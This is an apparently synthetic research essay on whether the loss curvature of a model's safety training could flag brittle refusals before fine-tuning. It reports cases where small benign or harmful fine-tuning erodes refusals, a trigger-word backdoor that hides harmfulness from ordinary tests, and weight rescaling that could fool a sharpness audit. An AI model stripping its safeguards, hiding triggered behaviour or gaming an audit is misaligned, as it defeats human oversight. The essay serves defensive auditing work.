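# Could curvature monitoring serve as an audit signal for brittle alignment training?

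## Safety training, later fine-tuning and the curvature of a loss

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches the model to predict what comes next, and safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Companies fine-tune many models already in use, training them a little further on company data to get a house style or better results on one task. This downstream tuning often weakens the refusals, and it can do so even when it is benign, meaning that the data contain nothing harmful.

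Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, refuses when asked how to rob a bank. After they trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, its reply to the same request opened with a plan for the heist. When they instead gave it the same amount of training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, it still refused.

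Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first demonstrations in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and measured the share of answers with the worst score. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction set, raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another general instruction set, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%. Only ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised it from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models show the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples. The models' attack success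 rates (the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing) rose from zero to 59.6% and 85.7%.

Safety training is brittle when a small amount of later fine-tuning removes most of its effect. A safety test on the released model can't reveal this, because the model's refusals are still intact. An auditor would therefore like to detect brittleness before any fine-tuning, from the checkpoint (the saved weights) alone. One possible warning sign is the curvature of a loss, which is roughly how steeply the model's error rises as its weights move.

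### Curvature and direction

A model's weights, listed as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model has billions of them. A loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the model with those weights does on some data. For language models it is usually the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to a target text, so a safety loss can use refusals to harmful requests as the targets. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. A direction v is an eigenvector of H if multiplying it by H only rescales it, so that Hv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along v, and the set of all eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

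If a fine-tuning run moves the weights from θ to θ + Δ, the loss afterwards is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the middle term drops out. The curvature term remains and splits along the eigenvectors as ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …), where cᵢ is the distance the run covers along eigenvector i.

For example, a model with only two weights, x and y, both at zero, might have a safety loss of ½(100x² + 0.01y²). The Hessian's eigenvalues are 100 along x and 0.01 along y. Fine-tuning that moves the weights by 0.1 along x raises the safety loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving them the same distance along y raises it by 0.00005, one ten-thousandth as much, and moving them ten times as far along y raises it by only 0.005.

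So the spectrum limits how much a move can raise the loss. For this model, a move of length 0.1 raises it by between 0.00005 and 0.5. The exact increase depends on the direction of the move, which the eigenvalues don't specify. The largest eigenvalue λ, here 100, is the sharpness. It determines the worst-case increase for moves no longer than ε, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives as ½λε², up to a normalising factor. Directional curvature is the curvature along the path that a run actually takes, calculated as ΔᵀHΔ divided by the squared length of Δ.

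The gap between the two widens with the number of weights. Suppose the model has a million weights, one with curvature 100 and all the others with 0.01. (Measured spectra do have a few outliers above a dense bulk.) A move of length 0.1 in a random direction then raises the loss by about 0.00005 on average, because hardly any of the move is along the steep weight. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, but argue that benign tuning does damage far too often for its directions to be random with respect to safety. If they are right, sharpness matters only in combination with whatever moves fine-tuning towards the steep directions.

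The expansion also holds only for small moves, and only experiments can show how small. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 150 million parameters, replaced its loss at successive checkpoints with a quadratic approximation, and continued training on the approximation. From the 80% mark onwards, the approximation predicted the true fall in loss to within a tenth for a further 5 to 10% of the whole run. At checkpoints in the first half, it broke down within 2% of the run. This is mildly encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from the end of training, where the approximation did best. But the experiment used a pre-training loss on web text, and the approximation could well do worse for a loss on refusals.

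The attack success rate may also not rise in proportion to the loss, because it counts answers. A model can assign much less probability to its refusals before any answer flips to compliance, and a small further rise in the loss may then flip many at once.

### The Fisher matrix

Much of the work on safety-trained models measures the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. Give the model an input x, let it generate an output y, and take the gradient of log p(y|x), the log-probability of that output, with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of this gradient with itself:

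F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ], with y sampled from the model.

The Fisher information matrix F describes how fast the model's output distribution changes as its parameters change. For a small parameter change Δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. Unlike the Hessian, the Fisher matrix never has negative eigenvalues.

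*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains how the Fisher matrix F relates to the Hessian H. The Hessian is a sum, H = G + R. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix G reflects the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs. The remainder R reflects the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights, multiplied by the model's errors. For the usual language-model loss, F equals G, so F equals H when the model fits its targets perfectly and the errors vanish. F also equals H when the targets follow the model's own output distribution, because the errors then cancel on average. Otherwise, the approximation gets worse as the errors grow.

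Springer and colleagues assume that, before any downstream tuning, the model's answers to safety prompts follow exactly the distribution that the developer wanted. They use this assumption to derive ½ΔᵀFΔ as the loss of safety. They call the assumption idealised and say that weaker conditions would do. It fits some models poorly. For example, Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of Cao and colleagues' harmful requests before any benign tuning.

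The empirical Fisher, a variant that takes less compute, uses fixed target outputs instead of samples from the model. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, considers it much less useful as a curvature matrix than the Fisher matrix. Suppose a model has one weight, its probability of refusing, p, is a logistic function of that weight, and refusal is the target. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix are then both p(1 − p), while the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)². At p = 0.5 all three are 0.25. At p = 0.99 the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are 0.0099, and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001. A large drop in the empirical Fisher during safety training can therefore be largely due to the model learning its targets.

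"Sharpness" can refer to two different quantities, and the difference matters to an auditor. One is the top eigenvalue of the full Hessian. Guo and colleagues instead use the largest eigenvalue of an empirical Fisher on refusal targets, computed separately for each weight matrix in each layer. The two quantities are on different scales and need not rise or fall together.

### Three losses with three curvatures

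Every loss has its own Hessian, and the studies that bear on brittleness measure different ones.

The pre-training loss measures the model's performance on ordinary text. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates spectra for open models of up to 100 billion parameters, using Wikipedia text as data. It lists monitoring for instabilities, collapse or a shift in the data as one use for such spectra. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects flatter pre-training solutions to less forgetting in later training, with 31% less forgetting in a one-billion-parameter model later trained on maths. The models retained more of their general capability, but it does not follow that refusals would also last longer.

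The safety loss scores the model on safety data, such as harmful requests with refusals as targets. The two-weight example used the curvature of this loss, or safety curvature, which bears most directly on how much a given change in the weights raises the safety loss. Guo and colleagues measure it alongside the curvature on a science quiz, which helps to distinguish effects specific to refusal from those common to any skill.

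The downstream loss measures the model's error on the fine-tuner's data, and its gradient and curvature determine the path of fine-tuning. In the theory of Springer and colleagues, this curvature bends the path towards directions to which safety is sensitive, even if the first steps avoid them. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has the customer's data and could measure this curvature, but an auditor who examines an open model before its release does not know who will fine-tune it or on what data.

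Evidence about one of these losses does not apply to another, even when their Hessians have the same eigenvalues. Suppose the two-weight model has a pre-training loss of ½(0.01x² + 100y²) in addition to its safety loss of ½(100x² + 0.01y²). Both have eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, but a move along y sharply raises the pre-training loss and barely changes the safety loss, while a move along x does the reverse.

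### What an audit signal has to do

A useful curvature signal would have to be computable from the checkpoint before any downstream tuning, rank models by how much safety they later lose, work across model families, be hard to manipulate, and add information beyond tests that need less compute. Meeting the first requirement shows only that curvature can be measured. A study that finds different curvature in intact and damaged models shows that curvature is associated with brittleness, but not that it predicts later safety loss.

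Ranking models by how easily fine-tuning weakens their refusal is hard because the result depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the model. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models from five families on five benign datasets, and 84 of the 138 runs raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. Most of these runs used LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices without changing the original weights. With LoRA, Alpaca weakened refusal in every run on the seven models of their main grid. GSM8K mostly left refusal intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. A signal computed from the checkpoint alone gives one number per model, so it cannot show that training on arithmetic problems weakens refusal in OLMo but not in most of the other models. Chance also affects the result, since runs that differed only in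 their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and 26 points apart in one case.

Safety measurements can mislead. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, after which it answered safety questions with single letters. Llama Guard, an automatic judge, marked many of those letters as unsafe. Harmfulness in their experiments also tended to rise in the first two passes through the data and then fall, so models may rank differently after one pass than after five. Tests of a curvature signal should probably use more than one judge and more than one stopping point.

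Eigenvalues are hard to compare across model families because they depend on the units of the weights. Halving the unit in which a weight is measured cuts the curvature along that weight to a quarter, although the model is the same. Architectures also differ in width, in the typical size of their weights and in how they normalise activations, so a sharpness of 100 in one family has no obvious equivalent in another. A warning threshold fitted on Llama models has to be tested on models from other developers.

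The dependence on units also makes sharpness readings open to manipulation. For example, suppose a model multiplies two weights, a and b, and has the loss ½(ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same product and so the same predictions, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that in networks with rectifier units, a common building block, this kind of rescaling can make the sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists pairs of matrices in modern language models that can be rescaled in the same way. Doubling the query matrix in an attention layer and halving the key matrix, for instance, leaves every prediction unchanged. A developer whose weights are out of balance could use such rescaling to lower a sharpness reading without making the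 safety training any sturdier.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) corrects for weight scale with an adaptive Hessian, which takes the size of each weight into account. An auditor could also bring paired matrices to equal size before measuring, as Kim does for training. But these corrections may discard information about how a model will respond to further training. Kim rescaled a checkpoint of 124 million parameters in a way that hardly changed its loss, resumed training, and ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 3.78 higher than without the rescaling. Two models with identical behaviour can thus respond differently to the same further training, and a curvature measure that ignores scale altogether will not distinguish them.

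The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune a copy on Alpaca and count the refusals, and 100 examples were enough to reveal brittleness in the models Guo and colleagues studied. Curvature monitoring has to take fewer resources than that trial, be more accurate, or catch what it misses. The trial can miss harmful behavior that appears only with a trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, with the harmful answers given only when the prompt contained three trigger words. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on their ordinary test and 63.3% with the trigger words added.

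## Measured spectra: a few large eigenvalues and a dense bulk

The Hessians of trained networks tend to have similar spectra. Almost all the eigenvalues lie in a dense bulk near zero, and a few outliers are much larger and separate from it. Researchers found this pattern in small image classifiers, where they can now largely explain it. Measurements of large language models' spectra are more recent and much coarser, and only part of the explanation applies to these models.

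### One outlier per class

The best-known early histograms come from Sagun and colleagues (2016, 2017), whose work Papyan (2018) summarises in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*. Their networks had only thousands of weights. One had a single hidden layer of 70 units and classified handwritten digits, and another had two layers of 30 units and classified synthetic data. The number of outliers often equalled the number of classes, so a network classifying ten digits had about ten outliers. Sagun and colleagues proposed that the architecture affects the bulk and the data determine the outliers.

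Papyan doubted that results from such small networks would hold at realistic sizes, and measured the Hessian of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights. The Hessian again had about one outlier eigenvalue per class on several standard image collections. Its magnitude also differed clearly between training images and held-out test images.

The outliers also depend on the architecture. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) followed the spectra of image classifiers through training and found that batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch, suppresses the outliers. They measured how far the outliers stand out as the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. So two networks can learn the same classes from the same images and still differ in sharpness because only one has normalisation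 layers.

### Why class averages produce outliers

The split of the Hessian into a Gauss–Newton part G and a remainder R, H = G + R, shows where the outliers come from. Take a classifier that gives each class k a score fₖ(x) and turns the scores into probabilities pₖ. Let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the two parts are

G = average over examples of Σₖ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ

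R = average over examples of Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²fₖ(x).

Here gₖ is the gradient the loss would have if k were the correct label, and ∇²fₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score for class k. Papyan computed the spectra of G and R separately. G had outliers at roughly the same positions as the full Hessian, and R had none. Most of the bulk came from R. In Papyan's experiments, R was never negligible and was sometimes larger than G, although Sagun and colleagues had suggested that it might be close to zero.

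For this loss, G equals the Fisher matrix, so an auditor who measures the Fisher matrix captures the outlier eigenvalues but misses much of the bulk. That is reasonable if brittleness depends on the few steepest directions, but not if the damage comes from many moderately curved directions together.

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, traced the outliers in G to class averages. G is an average of outer products ggᵀ, which equals mmᵀ plus the covariance of the gradients g, where m is their mean. If the gradients for all pictures of cats share a component, that component adds up over the examples and produces one large eigenvalue. The differences between individual pictures are spread over many directions, so each direction gets only a little curvature.

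For example, suppose there are ten classes whose mean gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each individual gradient is its class mean plus noise of length 3, spread evenly over 10,000 directions. The means contribute ten eigenvalues of 1/10 = 0.1, and the noise contributes 9/10,000 = 0.0009 in every direction. The ten outliers are therefore more than a hundred times larger than the bulk eigenvalues, even though the noise in each gradient is three times as long as the class mean.

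*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) attributes four features of the spectrum to the full three-level structure of classes, possible labels within each class, and individual examples. With C classes, the mean of all gradients produces the largest eigenvalue, and the differences between classes produce C − 1 further outliers. The differences between possible labels within a class produce a small separate bulk of C(C − 1) eigenvalues, and the variation between examples produces the main bulk. Ten classes would give one top outlier, nine others and a small bulk of 90. Papyan checked each attribution by subtracting the relevant component from the matrix and recomputing the spectrum, and the corresponding feature disappeared.

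Papyan also proved that the ratio of outliers to bulk in the Fisher spectrum predicts misclassification in multinomial logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers. This is some precedent for using a spectrum as a warning sign, but the ratio predicts error on the classifier's own task, with no further training after the spectrum is measured.

Gur-Ari and colleagues (2018), whose work Papyan also describes, found that a classifier's gradients during training lie mostly in the space spanned by the top eigenvectors of its Hessian. Training on a given loss therefore moves the weights mainly along directions in which that loss is steep. Downstream tuning follows the gradients of a different loss, so this result alone does not show that tuning will move the weights along the steep directions of the safety loss.

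### How sampling noise hides and inflates outliers

A measured Hessian is always an average over a limited sample of data. In *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020) treat it as the sum of the Hessian on the full data and a matrix of random noise from the choice of sample. They assume the full-data Hessian has low rank, meaning that only a few of its eigenvalues differ from zero.

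Under their assumptions, the eigenvalues of the noise fill a symmetric band from −2s to 2s, where s = σ√(P/b). P is the number of weights, σ measures how much the entries of the Hessian vary from one example to the next, and b is the number of examples in the sample, as long as the sample is a small share of the data. They prove that a true top eigenvalue λ larger than s is measured as λ + s²/λ. If λ is smaller than s, it cannot be distinguished from the band, and the largest measured eigenvalue is the edge of the noise, 2s.

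Suppose two models have true sharpness 20 and 10, and σ√P is 160 for both. The formula then gives the following readings.

| Examples in the sample | Edge of the noise band | Reading when true sharpness is 20 | Reading when true sharpness is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 32 | 32.8 | 32 |
| 400 | 16 | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| 1,600 | 8 | 20.8 | 11.6 |

With 25 examples both readings are pure noise, and with 100 the two models are still almost indistinguishable, although one is twice as sharp. If σ differed between the models, the flatter one could get the higher reading. Granziol and colleagues confirmed the inflation of the top eigenvalues on VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG11, and derived a similar result for the Gauss–Newton matrix, so replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix doesn't remove this inflation.

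The semicircular noise band is an idealisation. Papyan found that the eigenvalues of R follow a power law, which rules out the standard random-matrix distributions. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) allows for a bulk of almost any shape and still derives a specific formula for how the outliers shift with sample size, so the threshold does not seem to depend on the exact form of the noise. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, explains that only the sharp directions of the true loss remain distinguishable from the noise.

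Noise may matter less for language models on ordinary text. Granziol and Juarev measured the spectrum of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on 1,000 passages from the Pile, its training dataset, and found it essentially unchanged when they used thirty times as much data. Meterez and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in their 150-million-parameter model.

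Safety data are much scarcer. The 1,000 Pile passages could contain up to two million tokens. The 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues collected, each paired with a 50-token target refusal, would provide 16,500. That may be enough if the Hessian varies little from one refusal to the next, but we can't tell this from the experiments on ordinary text. As a first check, an auditor could compare readings from two halves of the safety data, then see whether the reading falls as the sample grows.

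### Power laws in language models

In language models, the division into outliers and bulk is less clear. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the spectra of well-trained image classifiers and language models follow a power law. The k-th largest eigenvalue is then roughly λ₁/kˢ for some exponent s, so a plot of eigenvalue against rank is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), which shares several authors with the later paper, had already described such spectra.

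Eigenvalues that follow a power law have no gap separating steep directions from flat ones. Suppose a model has 168 million weights and its kth eigenvalue is λ₁/k. The largest eigenvalue then makes up about 5% of the sum of all the eigenvalues, and those after the 8,192nd make up about half. At a minimum of the loss, a small random change to the weights increases the loss, on average, in proportion to that sum. Two models with the same sharpness can therefore respond differently to random weight changes, depending on how fast their eigenvalues fall off.

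Tang and colleagues also found that, during training, the power-law structure of a language model's spectrum predicted generalisation, which is the model's performance on data it was not trained on. They found that measures based on sharpness, which often work for image classifiers, were "nearly useless" for language models. Even among image classifiers, the link between sharpness and generalisation is unreliable. In one of Baskerville's comparisons, between two VGG-16 networks trained with different optimisers, the sharper solution had the better validation accuracy.

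Sharpness could fail to predict generalisation and still predict brittleness, since they are different outcomes. But this result weakens the case for carrying over intuitions about sharpness from image classifiers. It also suggests that an audit should record more of the spectrum than the largest eigenvalue.

### Differences and links between layers

Different parts of a transformer have very different spectra. Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured individual parameter blocks, such as the query or value matrices of an attention layer. They used the differences between blocks to explain why transformers train better with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, than with plain gradient descent. A single sharpness figure for the whole model may therefore come mostly from one type of layer, and the layers that matter for refusal may not be among the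 sharpest.

Measuring each layer separately avoids this but leaves out the interactions between layers. To test how much is lost, Granziol and Juarev multiplied the full Hessian of Qwen-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers, by a random vector, and compared the result with the one from using only each layer's own block of the Hessian. The average relative error was 0.94, and the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was 0.31. In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model after fine-tuning on code, the error was 1.21 and the similarity 0.004. Most of the effect on a layer came from changes elsewhere in the model.

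*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) seems to point the other way. It argues that a large number of classes makes the Hessian nearly block-diagonal, meaning that the diagonal blocks dominate the rest, and it notes that language models have more than 10,000 classes. The two results are compatible because many small blocks can add up. Suppose each of 27 off-diagonal blocks is a third as large as the diagonal block and their effects on a random vector are independent. Together they contribute √27/3 ≈ 1.7 times as much as the diagonal block, so ignoring them gives a relative error of about 0.87 and a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

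The layer-by-layer sharpness that Guo and colleagues use is a lower bound on the sharpness of the whole model, because the largest eigenvalue of a single block can never exceed that of the full matrix. It can still show which layers have changed, but it can miss a direction in which the loss curves sharply only when several layers move together, as they do in fine-tuning.

### Large negative eigenvalues at 70 and 120 billion parameters

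*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) reports the spectrum of one of the largest models with published spectra, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own larger model. Unexpectedly, the most negative eigenvalue was much larger in magnitude than the most positive one. The two were about −82,200 and 21,400 on Wikipedia text, and about −72,200 and 23,700 on news text. Nearly all the other eigenvalues were close to zero. Granziol used ten steps of the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates a spectrum from repeated products of the Hessian with a vector.

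A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards along that direction, so moving that way would reduce it. A minimum has no negative eigenvalues, and Granziol calls the result strange for a trained model. Granziol and Juarev again found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens. They suggest that the model has not memorised this text, but call the plot only indicative because they don't know the model's training data and lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with larger samples.

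Sampling noise could cause the negative eigenvalues, because the noise band extends as far below zero as above it. The choice of text could also cause them. In Pythia-12B, Granziol found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used more text from the Pile, the model's training data. With Wikipedia text, more data reduced all the eigenvalues but left large negative ones. In another test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, random tokens gave a spectrum with no outliers, while news text gave several, and their number grew with the sample.

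This could be a problem for measurements on safety data. An auditor will usually have to write new harmful requests and refusals, and their wording will differ from the developer's. If the model is not near a minimum for those refusals, the gradient term remains in the expansion of the safety loss, and a small step in the right direction would lower that loss. The largest positive eigenvalue then no longer gives the worst-case damage. An auditor who uses the Fisher matrix would not see the problem in its eigenvalues, because they are never negative.

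### Does one outlier per class survive a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens?

A language model is also a classifier whose classes are tokens, since at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If Papyan's pattern carried over unchanged, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have about 100,000 outliers. The ten-step runs on the largest models cannot test this because each run returns only ten values.

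Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 steps on their much smaller model, enough to resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. In models trained with batches of 1 or 64 sequences, the spectrum changed character at a rank of about 8,192, the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues lay largely in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for each token. The smaller eigenvalues formed a long power-law tail, and their eigenvectors spread over all types of layer roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each type.

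So the number of classes still sets a scale in the spectrum, but it marks the end of a long head that itself declines like a power law, instead of a count of isolated outliers. The pattern also depends on training. In the model trained with batches of 1,024 sequences, the concentration in the unembedding layer disappeared, which Meterez and colleagues attribute to Adam's rescaling of the weights. (They measured curvature both in the ordinary units and in the units that Adam's rescaling produces.)

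There are good reasons for the outliers to blur together. Papyan's analysis assumes equally common classes, but a word like "the" is many thousands of times as common as a rare token. If the tokens' mean gradients were equally long and at right angles to each other, each token's eigenvalue would be proportional to its frequency, and the outliers would form a long slope instead of a cluster. With 100,000 tokens, the smaller bulk of C(C − 1) eigenvalues would also need about 10 billion eigenvalues, more than an 8-billion-parameter model has.

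It is thus plausible that a model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens has about 100,000 large eigenvalues, but this is an extrapolation from one small model. If so, much of the sharpness on ordinary text reflects the output layer and token frequencies, and has little to do with refusal. Comparisons between model families would also be harder to interpret. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 one of about 128,000, so their spectra could differ for that reason alone. Refusals use a narrow range of opening words, so the spectrum of a safety loss may have far fewer large eigenvalues.

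### Sharpness follows the learning rate

Sharpness also depends on how the developer trained the model. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, in steps proportional to the learning rate η. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The weights approach the minimum if λ is between 0 and 2/η, and move away from it if λ is larger. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190 the factor is −0.9, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum but get closer to it. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weights are more than a hundred times as far from the minimum.

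Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness typically rises during training, which they call progressive sharpening, until it reaches about 2/η, this limit. It then oscillates around that value while the loss continues to fall, a state they call the edge of stability. The quadratic approximation can't explain this by itself, because its curvature is fixed. Damian and colleagues (2022) attribute the stability to the cubic term of the expansion, which pushes the weights back towards flatter regions when the oscillations grow.

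Adam has a similar limit on curvature measured in its rescaled units. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give it as 38/η for a common setting of Adam's momentum without weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). They trained small language models on web text with a learning rate that rose, stayed constant and then fell. Sharpness dropped during the rise, stayed near the limit during the constant phase and increased when the learning rate fell.

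To see whether this happens in large models, Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in public checkpoints of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 7B. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would increase the loss. It measures curvature along the direction of the update, and in their smaller models it tracked the largest eigenvalue in Adam's units well. In OLMo-2, critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of pre-training, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens. It kept rising during a further stage of 50 billion tokens in which the learning rate fell to zero.

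Meterez and colleagues also trained on their quadratic approximations with learning rates and batch sizes between a quarter and four times the original. Most of the training was within a factor of two of instability. The stability limit depended on the learning rate when batches were large, but on the ratio of learning rate to batch size when they were small, because the noise between small batches can destabilise training before the sharpness reaches 2/η. Their models, too, became sharper as the learning rate fell.

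The sharpness of different models is hard to compare because the limit on sharpness depends on the learning rate. Suppose two developers give the same model the same safety training, but one finishes with a learning rate ten times lower. The limit on sharpness is then ten times higher in that run, and its final checkpoint will probably be sharper, although the difference may be less than tenfold because sharpness doesn't always rise in proportion as the learning rate falls. An auditor could mistake this difference in sharpness for a difference in brittleness. To correct for it, the auditor would need the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the optimiser settings, which developers often don't publish.

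The problem is smaller when an auditor compares successive checkpoints from one developer who keeps the recipe fixed. The auditor could also divide the safety curvature by the curvature on an unrelated task, such as the science quiz of Guo and colleagues. The learning rate affects the curvature of many losses at once, so this ratio may be less sensitive to it than either figure alone. But edge-of-stability experiments track the curvature of the loss that the optimiser is reducing, and the curvature of a safety loss may behave differently when that loss makes up only a small part of the training mixture.

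### No spectrum of a safety loss

Kalra and colleagues also made the measurement closest to the auditor's question, which they call relative critical sharpness. They took an update computed on one set of data and found how large a step along it the model could take before its loss on a different set began to rise. They started from the pre-trained OLMo-2 7B and computed updates on various mixtures of maths and general web text. When the mixture was mostly maths, the relative sharpness for web text was about ten times as high as for the other tasks, so even small steps damaged the model's performance on web text. Across the tasks, the measure suggested that a mixture with about 70% web text would allow the largest safe steps. When they trained the model on 1 billion tokens, about 60% gave the best balance between maths and general knowledge.

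Curvature successfully forecast forgetting here, though only for a single model and with access to the fine-tuning data. The same procedure would work with refusals as the second dataset, for which Kalra and colleagues used web text, maths problems and general-knowledge questions. The other measurements used images, Wikipedia, news, code or pre-training text, so none of these studies recorded the curvature of a loss on harmful requests and refusals.

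## What it costs to estimate curvature in large models, and how accurate it is

An auditor has to estimate the spectrum of a safety loss without forming the Hessian, because the matrix is too large to store. For a model with 32 billion weights, it has about 10²¹ entries, which would take up about two billion terabytes at 16 bits each. Practical methods instead multiply the Hessian by vectors, which doesn't require the full matrix. They differ in how many of these products they use and how they combine them.

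### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute gradients in machine learning, can compute Hv exactly. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights. In the two-weight example with safety loss ½(100x² + 0.01y²), the gradient is (100x, 0.01y). For v = (1, 1), the dot product is 100x + 0.01y, and its gradient is (100, 0.01), which is Hv.

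Exact Hessian-vector products are hard to compute in large models. According to Granziol, the second differentiation they require doubles the memory needed for the network's intermediate results. The software usually used to split a large model across GPUs (the processors that run it) also discards the record of operations that this differentiation needs. Kalra and colleagues add that fast implementations of attention typically don't support second derivatives. Granziol's program, HessFormer, preserves the record by placing whole layers on separate GPUs, but only one GPU works at a time.

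Granziol and Juarev avoid the second differentiation with a central difference of gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

To estimate a Hessian-vector product, the program moves the weights a short distance ε along v and computes the gradient, does the same in the opposite direction, and divides the difference between the gradients by 2ε. Each product requires computing two ordinary gradients and runs on standard training software. On eight GPUs, this finite-difference method took 22.2 seconds per product for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a batch of 80 text sequences, while HessFormer took 89.6 seconds with a smaller batch of 32. In a separate test on eight GPUs, with 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the finite-difference method took 9.4 seconds. Granziol and Juarev don't explain why its two times differ, so 22 seconds is the more cautious figure.

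The time per product grows with the amount of text. If the 80 sequences also had 1,024 tokens each, the batch held about 82,000 tokens. At that speed, a product over the 10 million tokens that Meterez and colleagues used would take about 45 minutes. The 330 harmful instructions of Qi and colleagues, with short refusals as targets, would fit in one batch.

The accuracy of the central difference depends on the step ε. Suppose a model has one weight and its gradient is 100θ + 4,000θ³, so the true curvature at θ = 0 is 100. The central difference gives 100 + 4,000ε², which is 140 for ε = 0.1 and 100.4 for ε = 0.01. But if rounding adds an error of up to 10⁻⁶ to each gradient, the estimate can be off by up to 10⁻⁶/ε. This error is negligible at ε = 0.01 but can be as large as the curvature itself at ε = 10⁻⁸. The best step balances the two errors. Granziol and Juarev estimate it at 10⁻³ to 10⁻²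 for 32-bit numbers, with errors in the product of about 10⁻⁵. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, they estimate a step of about 0.1 and errors of about 10⁻².

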